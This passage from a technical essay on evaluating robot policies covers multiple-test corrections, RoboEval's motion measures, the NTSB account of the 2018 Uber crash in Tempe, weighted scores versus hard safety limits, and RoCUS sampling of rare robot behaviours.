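Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that misses its limit. Suppose a comparison on four measures gives these p-values:

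| Measure | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest clearance | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Mean jerk | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| Peak contact force | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Legibility | 0.300 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

With Bonferroni, only the difference in clearance is significant, whereas with Holm the differences in clearance, jerk and force all are. Both methods remain valid when measures are related, as jerk and SPARC usually are. N-SCORE results can go into the same table, because 1 divided by the largest value X has reached serves as a p-value. If the largest value is 50, for instance, the p-value is 0.02.

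Comparing k policies in pairs takes k(k − 1)/2 tests, so 15 policies need 105 tests for each measure. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE to this problem. It gives each pairwise comparison a share of the total allowed risk. When the test settles one comparison, its share passes to those still open, much as Holm's limits become less strict further down the list. The method also favours running the policies that will help most to settle the open comparisons.

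AnyRank fully ranked four RoboArena policies with about half as many real runs as Bonferroni needed. The saving was much smaller in some other tests. For example, ranking five simulated policies took 1,102 runs instead of 1,170. With seven RoboArena policies and 5,106 runs, AnyRank could not separate the top five. The benchmark's own leaderboard method, which does not limit the risk of a wrong ranking, ranked all seven after 2,450 runs but gave a different order after 5,106.

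Corrections only work if the evaluator counts every test, including those left out of the paper. It is simpler to name one main measure and one summary of it before the trials, and to present the rest as description. Otherwise, an evaluator with the 20 runs from the earlier example could favour the erratic policy by reporting the median, or the steady one by reporting the worst tenth.

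## Whether the measures agree with success and with one another

If smoother policies also succeeded more often and hit fewer things, an evaluator could measure just one of these qualities. *RoboEval*, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, can show fairly directly whether these qualities occur together, because it records success and 13 other measures on the same runs.

The benchmark has eight tasks: lifting a tray, lifting a pot, packing a box, turning a valve, handing over a rod, stacking two blocks, picking up a book, and shelving a book. Each task comes in several versions, with objects in fixed or varied positions and orientations. The benchmark also includes more than 3,000 human demonstrations. The policies in the 2026 revision include ACT, a fairly small network that predicts short sequences of actions, and three large vision-language-action models (π0.5, GR00T and X-VLA).

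The 13 other measures are partial progress, completion time, number of steps, three path lengths (hand travel, hand rotation and joint travel), jerk of the hand and of the joints, collisions with the surroundings, collisions between parts of the robot, slips, and two measures of how well the arms move together. Across eight tasks and these 13 measures, the policy with the highest success rate on a task came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons.

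A policy picked at random from four would come first in about 26 of the 104 comparisons. Partial progress is close to a measure of success. If the most successful policy led on progress in all eight tasks, it led in only 26 of the other 96 comparisons. Counting first places is crude, since a policy can come second narrowly, but success was clearly a poor guide to which policy moved best.

On box packing, π0.5 succeeded in 54 per cent of runs and ACT in 48 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. If each had 50 runs, as the even percentages suggest, the difference was three successes. ACT moved more smoothly, with a quarter of π0.5's jerk, and took the shortest path of any policy.

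The gap can be just as large between policies that nearly always fail. One policy succeeded in 4 per cent of runs and averaged 23.6 self-collisions per run, while another succeeded in 6 per cent and averaged 2.0. Neither is useful for the task yet, but the first would put a real robot through far more self-collisions during further testing.

### Which measures overlap

*RoboEval* computed a Spearman correlation between every pair of measures, across all tasks and policies. This correlation compares rankings instead of raw values, so it detects when one measure consistently rises or falls as the other rises, even if the relationship isn't linear. The paper then grouped the measures, treating two as close when their correlation was near 1 or −1.

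The groups largely matched the four categories the team chose beforehand: outcome, efficiency, safety and stability, and coordination. Measures within a category therefore tend to share some information, but the whole set does not reduce to a single factor. Pooling the tasks may exaggerate some of the overlap, because a long task takes more time and more movement whichever policy performs it. Duration and path length would therefore be correlated across tasks even if they were unrelated within each task.

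Results from one of the tasks show both overlap and separation:

| Measure (average per run) | Human demonstrations | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 0% |
| Steps | 84 | 974 |
| Hand's path (m) | 0.42 | 4.34 |
| Joints' path (rad) | 1.56 | 27.4 |
| Hand's rotation (rad) | 1.11 | 19.4 |
| Hand's mean jerk (m/s³) | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Joints' mean jerk (rad/s³) | 96 | 115 |
| Collisions with the surroundings | 0.24 | 3.22 |
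| Self-collisions | 0 | 9.3 |
| Slips | 0 | 0 |

The number of steps and the three path lengths are all 10 to 18 times higher for X-VLA, so an evaluator with one of them would learn little from the others. Jerk hardly differs. The slip counts are equal, probably because X-VLA rarely held an object.

Success still separated the policies more strongly than any other measure. The team judged this by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the policies' scores divided by their mean. For success it was at least 1 in every condition. Partial progress and self-collisions came next, while slips and the number of steps varied little between policies.

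Part of this lead comes from dividing by the mean, which inflates the coefficient of variation when the mean is small, and most success rates were low. Suppose two policies succeed in 4 and 12 per cent of runs. The mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, so the coefficient is 0.5. Their failure rates are 96 and 88 per cent, which gives a coefficient of 0.04 for the same results. It would be fairer to compare how many runs it takes to tell two policies apart with each measure.

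The first version of *RoboEval*, from 2025, also correlated the behaviour measures with success run by run. The correlation was significant for 59.4 per cent of task-measure pairs, far more than chance would produce, but for some measures its direction changed from task to task. Some of these correlations are close to automatic, because a successful run ends when the task is done, whereas a failed one may continue until time runs out, so the robot travels further and has more chances to hit something.

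All of these results come from one set of simulated two-armed tasks. Most policies failed most of the time, so their averages mainly reflect how robots behave when they fail. The overlaps could differ among policies that nearly always succeed.

*Beyond Task Success* provides some evidence on such policies, from the tabletop benchmark LIBERO:

| Policy | Success | Roughness of commands | Jump between action sequences | Movement of other objects |
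|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.3% | 0.098 | 0.298 | 0.673 |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.1% | 0.117 | 0.156 | 0.036 |
| X-VLA | 95.8% | 0.245 | 0.161 | 0.736 |

Roughness here is the average second difference of the commands, which corresponds to acceleration. The jump is the change in command when the robot finishes one predicted sequence and starts the next. FastWAM has the lowest roughness of the three, yet it moved objects outside the task about 19 times as far as VLA-JEPA did. X-VLA has the highest roughness, but its jumps are small, so most of its roughness must arise within the sequences. The object figures cover only runs in which the software could recover the target object's position, so the figures for different policies may not come from exactly the same starts.

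### Predicting success from smoothness

Smoothness can sometimes predict which policies will succeed. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, 2026) trained 281 policies to grasp a network cable's connector with a five-fingered hand and plug it in, and ran about 1,700 trials on a real robot. Before the trials, they fed each policy recorded observations it had not trained on and computed 67 measures from its predictions. They counted a measure's correlation with success as reliable only if it remained significant after correction for multiple tests and kept its sign when they left out any one policy.

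Five measures passed: mean speed, path length, path length relative to the direct route, jerk and spectral power of the predicted motion. Their correlations with the insertion rate ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, so policies that predicted shorter, smoother paths plugged the connector in more often. Policies whose predictions jittered tended to hover at the socket and miss it.

The five measures amount to one finding, because they correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99. Every prediction covered the same 50 frames, so mean speed is little more than path length divided by a constant. The measures passed only for 21 versions of one type of policy, at the insertion step. None of the 67 measures predicted how often the hand would pick up the connector, and none worked across different types of policy. A developer could use smoothness to decide which versions of a policy to try first on the robot,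 but not to choose between a policy that uses camera images and one that uses 3D points.

### Why low jerk is no mark of skill

In *RoboEval*, policies often had lower jerk than the human demonstrators but took far longer. An obvious explanation is that the policies moved slowly, which lowers mean jerk.

In the X-VLA example, the robot's hand moved about 4.5 millimetres per step, compared with 5.0 for the human demonstrations, so slow movement doesn't explain the extra time well. The robot took longer because its hand travelled ten times as far. Because mean jerk is an average, a robot that wanders for a thousand steps can score the same as one that moves equally smoothly and finishes in eighty.

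The way policies generate actions may also smooth the motion. Training that minimises the average error pulls a policy towards the average of the demonstrations, in which individual tremors partly cancel out. Some policies also predict overlapping sequences of actions and average them. People who steer a robot remotely make many small corrections, which add jerk to the demonstrations. *RoboEval* does not separate these explanations. Replaying the demonstrations at the policy's speed and with the same smoothing, then comparing the two on the same part of the task, could do so.

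A robot that barely moves gets the best jerk score. In *Beyond Task Success*, the policy π0 failed about a third of its LIBERO runs, and in more than a quarter of those failures its commands hardly changed. Jerk is more informative for comparing runs of similar duration and outcome, as in Bassi's comparison of operators.

### Qualities that conflict

Sometimes improving one quality makes another worse. Zhou and colleagues measured three controllers for a simulated robot crossing a floor with obstacles:

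| Controller | Average jerk (thousandths) | Heading score | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by imitation | 0.70 | 0.877 | 0.262 |
| Hand-designed | 1.84 | 0.819 | 0.309 |
| Random-tree planner | 0.42 | 0.798 | 0.312 |

The learned policy headed most directly for its target and passed closest to the obstacles. The planner was the smoothest and kept the most clearance, but was the least direct. Three controllers are too few to establish a general trade-off, although any detour around an obstacle lowers the heading score.

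Exaggerating a motion for legibility lengthens the path, by 3.7 per cent in the earlier example with two objects. Keeping clear of an obstacle can also hide the robot's intention. Suppose a jug stands at (0.35, 0.5) in that example, just to the right of the route to the right-hand object:

| Path passes through | Path length (m) | Smallest distance to the jug (m) | P(right) halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
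| (0.30, 0.5) | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| (0.15, 0.5), the direct path | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The most cautious path gives the observer no information until the hand is halfway there, while the most legible path passes five centimetres from the jug. An observer who knows that the robot avoids jugs would make some allowance for the detour, so the conflict between caution and legibility may be milder than it appears from these figures.

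Smoothing a robot's commands can delay a stop. Suppose a robot receives 20 speed commands a second and follows the average of the last ten. If its hand is moving at 1 metre per second when the policy commands a stop, the average takes almost half a second to reach zero and the hand travels another 22 centimetres, yet the motion would have an excellent smoothness score. Letting emergency stops bypass the averaging avoids this delay, provided that the system can detect the emergency.

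Evaluators should therefore measure the delay as well. *CoLA-Flow Policy* (2026) reports response time separately from smoothness and success, but defines it as the delay between sensor input and the policy's output. This measure would miss any delay added by a filter applied after the policy.

### The 2018 collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. A human operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

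| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 72 | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 70 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Steering around is no longer possible; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
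| 0.2 | 65 | Suppression ends; the car sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking up to those two limits would then prevent the collision, it did so. If not, it only slowed gradually and alerted the operator, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

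The car covered about 19 metres during the one-second pause. Removing the pause alone would not have allowed full braking in time, because under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its deceleration limit of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 56 km/h, or to about 37 km/h with the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards. These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly and that the car brakes even when it can't avoid the collision.

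Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. A car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. The Board accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable in a system under development, but it criticised the system for not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable, which it said increased the risk, particularly in combination with the pause.

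The braking rules only partly explain the crash. Most of the 5.6 seconds passed before the software recognised any emergency, partly because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and insufficient state oversight.

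The claim that Uber was pursuing a smoother ride comes from the press. Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault* summarises a Business Insider investigation, which reported that managers had pressed engineers to tune the car for smoothness before a demonstration, which meant it would respond to less of what it detected. The commentary *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains that a car gives a smoother ride if it brakes for fewer things. This is plausible, but the Board did not include ride comfort in its findings or give it as the reason for the pause.

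Early coverage also simplified the technical faults. *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber's Fatal Pedestrian Collision* quotes Uber's statement, from an earlier NTSB report, that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. The final report describes the narrower rules above. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to the Board, the software could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk but did not account for the possibility that they were trying to cross.

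Uber later removed the pause and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 kilometres per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. Most of that improvement came from recognising her and predicting her path earlier.

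### Weighted scores and hard limits

When measures disagree about which policy is better, a weighted score can combine them into an overall comparison. It puts every measure on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Genua and colleagues mention two choices this involves, how to scale the measures and how to weight them. The choice of scaling alone can determine which policy scores higher.

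Suppose an evaluator gives collisions and jerk equal weight, and scales each measure so that the best policy in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Four invented policies have these results:

| Policy | Runs with a collision | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Score when compared with Jerky | Score when compared with Clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 4% | 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Careful | 1% | 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
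| Jerky | 1% | 13 | 0.50 | – |
| Clumsy | 31% | 4 | – | 0.25 |

The order of Smooth and Careful depends on the third policy, even though neither has changed. Careful ranks above Smooth when the third policy is Jerky, and below it when the third policy is Clumsy. Jerky widens the jerk scale, which makes the difference between 3 and 5 look small, and Clumsy widens the collision scale in the same way. Fixing the ends of each scale before the trials prevents the third policy from changing the order.

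Averaging overlapping measures gives extra weight to whatever they share. An equal-weighted average of *RoboEval*'s 13 measures would give 38 per cent of the total weight to time, steps and the three path lengths, which largely repeat one another. The first version of *RoboEval* instead plotted each policy's scaled measures on a radar chart and noted that ACT's polygon covered the largest area. That area depends on the order of the axes. On a chart with four axes, for example, scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 enclose a triangle, but reordering them as 1, 0, 1 and 0 reduces the area to zero.

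The alternative is to set safety limits first, reject any policy that breaks them, and compare the remaining policies on everything else. If collisions are allowed in at most 2 per cent of runs, Smooth is rejected, however low its jerk. If the limit is 5 per cent, both Smooth and Careful qualify, and Smooth has lower jerk.

The main argument for hard limits is that good results elsewhere can't compensate for breaking them. In a weighted score, enough extra speed or smoothness will eventually outweigh another injury. Limits are also easier to explain to the people who work beside the robot. But a policy at 1.9 per cent can pass while one at 2.1 per cent fails, and SafeVLA-Bench showed how much the result can depend on the choice of force limit. An evaluator also needs to compare the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval, because a policy may have stayed below the limit by luck.

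Weighted scores make more sense when the costs of all outcomes can be compared. If a robot sorts parcels in an area that people can't enter, the operator can put a price on a dented box, a lost minute and a worn gearbox. A policy that dents slightly more boxes but works much faster may then be better, and a strict limit on dents would waste money. A single number can also serve as a training reward, although a policy will exploit any mistake in the weights.

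For robots near people, setting limits on contact with people and then comparing policies on the remaining measures seems the better choice. If one policy is at least as good as the other on all of those measures and better on at least one, it is the better policy and the measures don't need weights. Otherwise, the evaluator can report the trade-off and let the buyer decide, since a hospital and a warehouse may have different priorities.

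The choice of which quality to limit also matters. The car in Tempe had hard limits on braking and jerk, and the software had to avoid collisions within them. A jerk limit is sensible for ordinary motion, but it should be overridden when the robot is about to hit someone.

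## Why random trials miss rare behaviours, and how sampling can find them

A limit such as "collisions in at most 2 per cent of runs" is only useful if testers can tell whether a policy meets it. Random trials can check a limit that loose, but they quickly become impractical for rarer behaviours. If each run has a probability p of showing some behaviour, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without it is

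(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of n clean runs, (1 − p)^n, to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest collision rate consistent with those runs at 95 per cent confidence. For 60 clean runs it is 4.9 per cent, and 3/n is a good approximation. A tester who sees no collisions in 60 runs can rule out a collision rate of 10 per cent, but not one of 3 per cent.

| True rate | Chance that 60 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
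|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.4% | 29,956 |

A robot that does 500 tasks a day would show a one-in-10,000 behaviour about every three weeks. Looking for it on hardware would take 500 hours at a minute per run. A developer can learn little about the cause from a single sighting, and would need about 157,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of collecting ten examples.

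### Taking the worst runs out of many

Simulation makes it practical to run a policy on a large number N of random tasks. A tester can then look at the k runs with the most extreme values, which is called top-k selection. However, how extreme those runs are depends largely on N.

Suppose an arm moves roughly for three different reasons, with invented frequencies and jerk values. The last four columns show the typical make-up of the ten roughest runs:

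| Cause | Share of tasks | Mean jerk (m/s³) | N = 40 | N = 200 | N = 1,000 | N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the far corner | 0.1% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Target beside the divider | 1% | 12 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Long reach | 5% | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| None of these | 93.9% | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the "worst" examples from 40 runs are ordinary, while all ten from 20,000 runs show the same extreme case. No column contains all three causes. The tester could also raise k to inspect more of the worst runs, but covering all three causes in 20,000 runs would take the worst 1,220, and the tester would need to know the frequencies beforehand to choose that number.

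Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with their hand-designed controller for crossing a floor with obstacles. They looked for obstacle layouts that let the robot travel in a nearly straight line. *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (Zhou, 2023) reports that the straightest 50 runs out of 100 hardly revealed that these layouts have a clear corridor along the diagonal. The straightest 50 out of 10,000 showed a completely open corridor, but not the small clusters of obstacles that often stood at its two ends. The clusters matter because they show that the controller keeps steering around an obstacle after the robot has passed it.

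### Tasks that are both likely and revealing

RoCUS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose instead, gives every task a weight and then draws tasks in proportion to their weights. The weight is a product of two numbers:

weight(t) = π(t) × (closeness of the behaviour on task t to the target behaviour)

Here π(t) is the probability of task t under the task distribution. In Bayesian terms, π(t) is the prior, the closeness is the likelihood, and the resulting distribution over tasks is the posterior. The researchers acknowledge that they use these terms loosely, since nobody is updating a belief. A task gets a high weight if the robot is likely to encounter it and it brings out the behaviour clearly.

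The idea came from image classification. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) searched for images that a classifier would label with a chosen level of confidence. Among 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, only 12 made the classifier about equally confident in two digits, and these covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs. The sampler produced such images for 38 pairs. Part of this gain probably came from blurry images, because the sampler rarely succeeded with a program that generated sharper ones.

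In RoCUS's *matching mode*, the tester names a target value b*, such as a commute of exactly one hour. Very few tasks will hit the value exactly, so a search that accepted only exact matches would have nothing to guide it. RoCUS therefore allows some tolerance:

closeness = exp(−(b − b*)² / 2σ²)

where b is the value of the behaviour measure and σ sets the tolerance. Booth and colleagues had fixed σ at 0.05. That works for confidence, which always lies between 0 and 1, but for a distance it would mean something different in metres and in centimetres. In RoCUS the tester instead chooses α, roughly the share of ordinary runs that should count as close to the target. The program then sets σ so that a share α of ordinary runs falls within √3σ of b*. The factor √3 appears because an even spread of values from −√3σ to √3σ has a standard deviation of σ.

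Suppose a measure is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the target is 0.5 and α is 0.1. The window that contains a tenth of all runs extends from 0.45 to 0.55, so √3σ = 0.05 and σ is about 0.029. The closeness is 1 for a task with b = 0.5, 0.58 at b = 0.53, 0.22 at b = 0.55 and 0.002 at b = 0.60.

*Maximal mode* is for measures with no natural target, where the tester just wants high values. (For low values, the tester flips the sign.) RoCUS first expresses b as a number of standard deviations above its mean, b₀, then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

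β = 1 / (1 + exp(−b₀))

The target is β = 1, and α sets the tolerance as before. If the measure follows a normal distribution and α is 0.1, σ comes to about 0.125 and the closeness values are:

| Standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Maximal mode gives a run six standard deviations above the mean only 7 per cent more weight than a run three above it, so despite its name it does not search for the maximum. Once a behaviour is pronounced, how often it appears in the sample depends mostly on the probability of the task.

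### The sampling loop

Nobody can list every task with its weight, so RoCUS uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution by taking small random steps. For a policy that always behaves the same way on the same task, it works as follows:

1. Run the policy on random tasks to estimate how often each value of b occurs, and calculate σ from α.
2. Pick a starting task at random, run the policy on it and calculate the task's weight.
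3. Change the task slightly at random, for example by moving the target a few centimetres. Run the policy again and calculate the new weight.
4. Divide the new weight by the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new task. Otherwise move there with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Record the current task, even if it is the same as before, and return to step 3.
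6. At the end, discard the early records, which still depend on the starting task.

In the worked example, suppose all tasks are equally likely and the current one has b = 0.55. If the altered task has b = 0.52, the ratio is 3.5 and the program moves to it. If the altered task has b = 0.57, the ratio is 0.24, so the program moves to it about one time in four.

Because the program occasionally moves to a worse task, it can spend time at each task in proportion to that task's weight. Suppose task B has four times the weight of task A. The program accepts every proposed move from A to B, but only a quarter of those from B to A. Moves in the two directions balance when the program spends four times as long at B. This assumes that the program is as likely to propose B when at A as it is to propose A when at B. Near the edge of the permitted region, these probabilities may differ, and RoCUS then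 adjusts the acceptance probability to compensate.

If the policy acts partly at random, the program treats the policy's random numbers as part of the task, changing them along with the layout and accepting or rejecting both together. Zhou's team did this for a planner that builds its route from random arm poses. It should also be possible for a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers, though the program would have many more numbers to search over.

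### What the searches found

Zhou and colleagues tried RoCUS on two simulated tasks, crossing a floor with obstacles and reaching under a table divider with a seven-jointed arm. On each task, they tested a learned policy, the hand-designed controller and the random-tree planner. Each search recorded 10,000 samples, discarded the first half, and took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with one graphics card.

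On the floor, they searched for obstacle layouts in which each robot strayed least from a straight line. This search exposed the imitation policy's two faults described earlier. The sampled layouts had obstacles right beside its route, and it went mostly to the left, while the other two controllers produced routes on both sides of the diagonal. The leftward bias is unlikely to be a sampling accident, because it appeared in many searches from new starting points. Nothing in the network's design favours either side.

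The team convincingly attributes the close passes to the smoothed demonstrations. It attributes the leftward bias to chance in the data or the training, but only by ruling out other causes. Retraining on the same demonstrations plus their mirror images would be a good test, because the bias should shrink if the data caused it.

The table compares averages on ordinary tasks with averages on the tasks that RoCUS sampled, for five searches on the floor task:

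| Search | Hand-designed | Imitation policy | Random-tree planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least deviation from a straight line | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Lowest jerk (thousandths) | 1.84 → 1.46 | 0.70 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.28 |
| Lowest heading score | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.877 → 0.784 | 0.798 → 0.669 |
| Smallest average clearance | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Greatest average clearance | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |

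Every average moved in the intended direction, but the size of the shift varied a lot. The imitation policy's deviation fell by only a fifth. Either few layouts let that policy go straight, or the search did not find the ones that do. The jerk search targeted the smoothest runs, so it does not show when these robots move roughly.

For the arm, the researchers searched for targets the hand could reach with the least travel. The planner's average travel fell from 3.74 to 1.19, and its short routes were mostly to targets on the left. From the starting pose, the arm can reach some left-hand targets by moving its joints steadily to their final angles, but every right-hand target needs at least one intermediate pose. The policy trained by reinforcement learning found short routes to targets on both sides.

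This asymmetry also helped to repair the hand-designed arm controller. The researchers used RoCUS to find the targets where the hand finished closest to its goal, and noticed that the controller's few successes were all on the left. The controller steered only the hand, and a separate program worked out the joint angles. The hand alone always reached its target in simulation, but the rest of the arm often caught on the divider.

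The controller had kept the hand 7 to 10 centimetres from the divider. The team increased this margin to 20 centimetres, which also pulled the rest of the arm clear. New samples then included targets on both sides. The paper describes the improvement as drastic but does not give the new success rate.

### Would random trials have found the same things?

Random trials would probably have revealed RoCUS's main findings too. If the arm controller succeeds in about 15 per cent of runs, 200 random targets would give about 30 successes, and a plot would show them all on the left. The imitation policy's tight routes show up in its ordinary average clearance, which is the lowest of the three controllers. A tester could find its leftward bias by counting left and right turns. RoCUS usefully drew attention to these faults, but they are far more common than one run in 10,000.

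Very rare behaviours also cause a problem in step 1. RoCUS calculates σ from random runs, and if α is 0.0001, only about one random run in 10,000 falls inside the window. Estimating σ reliably would take many times 10,000 runs, and the method is supposed to avoid needing so many. The tester can set σ by hand instead, but then doesn't know what share of runs counts as close.

For common behaviours, a tester can sample from the same distribution more simply by running the policy on random tasks and keeping each one with a probability equal to its closeness. In the worked example, this would keep about 720 tasks out of 10,000, all independent of one another. RoCUS would record 5,000 after discarding the first half, but neighbouring records are similar or identical, so they contain less information than 5,000 independent tasks would. With α at 0.001, the simple method would keep only about seven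 tasks, and RoCUS should do better. The paper compares RoCUS only with top-k selection, which is a weaker baseline than the simple method.

RoCUS also needs the behaviour to change gradually from task to task. If jerk rises steadily as the target approaches the far corner, each step in that direction raises the weight, and the program moves towards the tasks with the most jerk. If jerk is ordinary everywhere except in one tiny region, nearby tasks give no sign of it, and the search is little better than random. Smallest clearance is therefore a better measure to search on than a yes-or-no record of collisions.

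### Clusters that a search can miss

Suppose the arm shakes for targets in two distant corners and moves smoothly in between. A search that starts near one corner may never reach the other. In the worked example, a task with b = 0.8 has a closeness below 10⁻²³, so the program will almost never move to it from a task near the target value. It can cross a region of such tasks only if a single random change jumps over the whole region.

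In the arm experiment, the left and right target regions were 10 centimetres apart and the typical sideways change was also 10 centimetres, so the sampler could easily jump between them. Other tasks may have wider gaps.

Zhou and colleagues plotted the behaviour value at each step and concluded from its rapid fluctuation that the search was moving freely. But the value can fluctuate just as rapidly when the search is stuck in one cluster, because different clusters may have the same behaviour values. Running several searches from different starting points is a better check, and the team did this for the imitation policy.

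In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) build on RoCUS and warn that widely separated clusters can bias the sample. They run several searches in parallel and can also start with flattened weights and sharpen them in stages. For example, raising the closeness to the power of 0.1 turns 10⁻²³ into about 0.005, a barrier small enough for a search to cross.

On small problems, researchers can directly check a sampling method's coverage of failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) used a very long series of random runs to collect reference failures for problems such as a simulated lunar lander, then measured how well each method's samples covered them.

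Another way to test a search is to plant a fault and see whether the search finds it. When Booth and colleagues found hardly any ambiguous images with the sharper image generator, they did not know whether the sampler had failed or such images were rare. So they trained a second classifier to be undecided between neighbouring digits. The sampler found ambiguous images for all ten pairs they tried, and they concluded that the original classifier was seldom undecided about sharp images. A robotics team could run the same test by making a policy shake for targets in one small region. Even then, as Booth's team points out, a search that finds no bad examples does not prove that the system has no defects.

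### Cost and frequency

Every proposed task requires a complete rollout. The experiments above took between a third of a second and about a second per sample, because the simulations were simple and the policies small. If a rollout of a large policy in a detailed kitchen takes a minute, 10,000 samples take a week on one machine. Several machines can share the work, but each separate search has to discard its early samples.

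More complicated scenes also have more variables to search. The arm task has three and the floor task has 30, while a kitchen could have hundreds. Booth and colleagues describe sampling in high-dimensional spaces as an open problem. They stopped after 500 samples in a case where each image took almost four seconds to render and classify.

The samples do not show how often a behaviour occurs. If 90 per cent of the sampled runs are jerky, that is because the program looked for jerky runs. Step 4 only compares two weights, so the overall frequency cancels out. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) writes the distribution of failures as a fraction whose denominator, which covers all possible trajectories, is the probability of failure. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm never has to calculate that denominator.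 The samples can still show relative frequencies. If the search has covered all the clusters and four-fifths of the samples have targets on the left, then about four-fifths of the tasks that bring out the behaviour have targets on the left.

### Who writes down the task distribution?

RoCUS needs a formula or program for π(t). For the arm, Zhou and colleagues made every target in two boxes equally likely. For a robot in someone's home, π(t) would have to give how often a glass stands at the edge of the table, how often a child reaches across, and how often both happen together. Dawson and Fan call the need to know this distribution a notable limitation of their own method. They suggest estimating the distribution from past data, or looking for methods that still work when the distribution is partly wrong.

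Errors in the task distribution π(t) matter most for rare situations, because those have the least data. If π(t) makes a child at the table a hundred times too rare, the search will show such cases about a hundred times too rarely, and if it leaves children out, no number of samples will include one. Writing the distribution down lets testers see these assumptions and rerun the search with different ones. Ordinary random trials also depend on a task distribution, though often nobody has stated it.

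### Representative or extreme cases

Zhou and colleagues argue that representative examples are at least as important as extreme ones. They imagine a self-driving car that swerves violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. Knowing this is largely useless if the car will only drive in New York City. The tester would learn more from a milder swerve that happens at low speed whenever a pedestrian steps towards the car.

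This is a good argument when the goal is understanding or debugging. Someone who works beside a robot needs to know what it usually does near them, and a developer with limited time should fix the fault that affects the most runs. The researchers also say that representative examples help people form a better mental model of the robot, but they did not test this with people. An experiment could show one group representative examples and another group extreme ones, then ask both to predict what the robot will do next.

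The argument is weaker for safety, because a rare failure can do more total harm than a common one. Suppose a policy knocks over a cup in one run in 100, costing €5, and hits someone in the face in one run in 100,000, which a court values at €50,000. The cups cost 5 cents per run on average and the injuries 50 cents. If both count as equally pronounced collisions, RoCUS will return a thousand cups for every injury. Only about five of 5,000 samples would be injuries, and a search that moved in small steps could easily miss them all.

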